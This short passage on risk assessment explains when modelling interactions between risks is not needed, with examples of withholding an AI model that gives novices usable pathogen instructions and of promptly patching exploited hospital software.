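An assessor can quickly check whether interactions between risks would change a decision by estimating the scenario again with a shared provider down and the usual responders busy. If the decision stays the same, there is no reason to build a network of the risks. For example, a developer that finds its model gives novices usable instructions for making a pathogen should withhold the model, whether or not a power cut would make the outbreak worse. There is also no reason to build a network first when speed matters more than completeness.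 An engineer who discovers that attackers are using a flaw in hospital software should repair it before anyone studies what else might fail that week.
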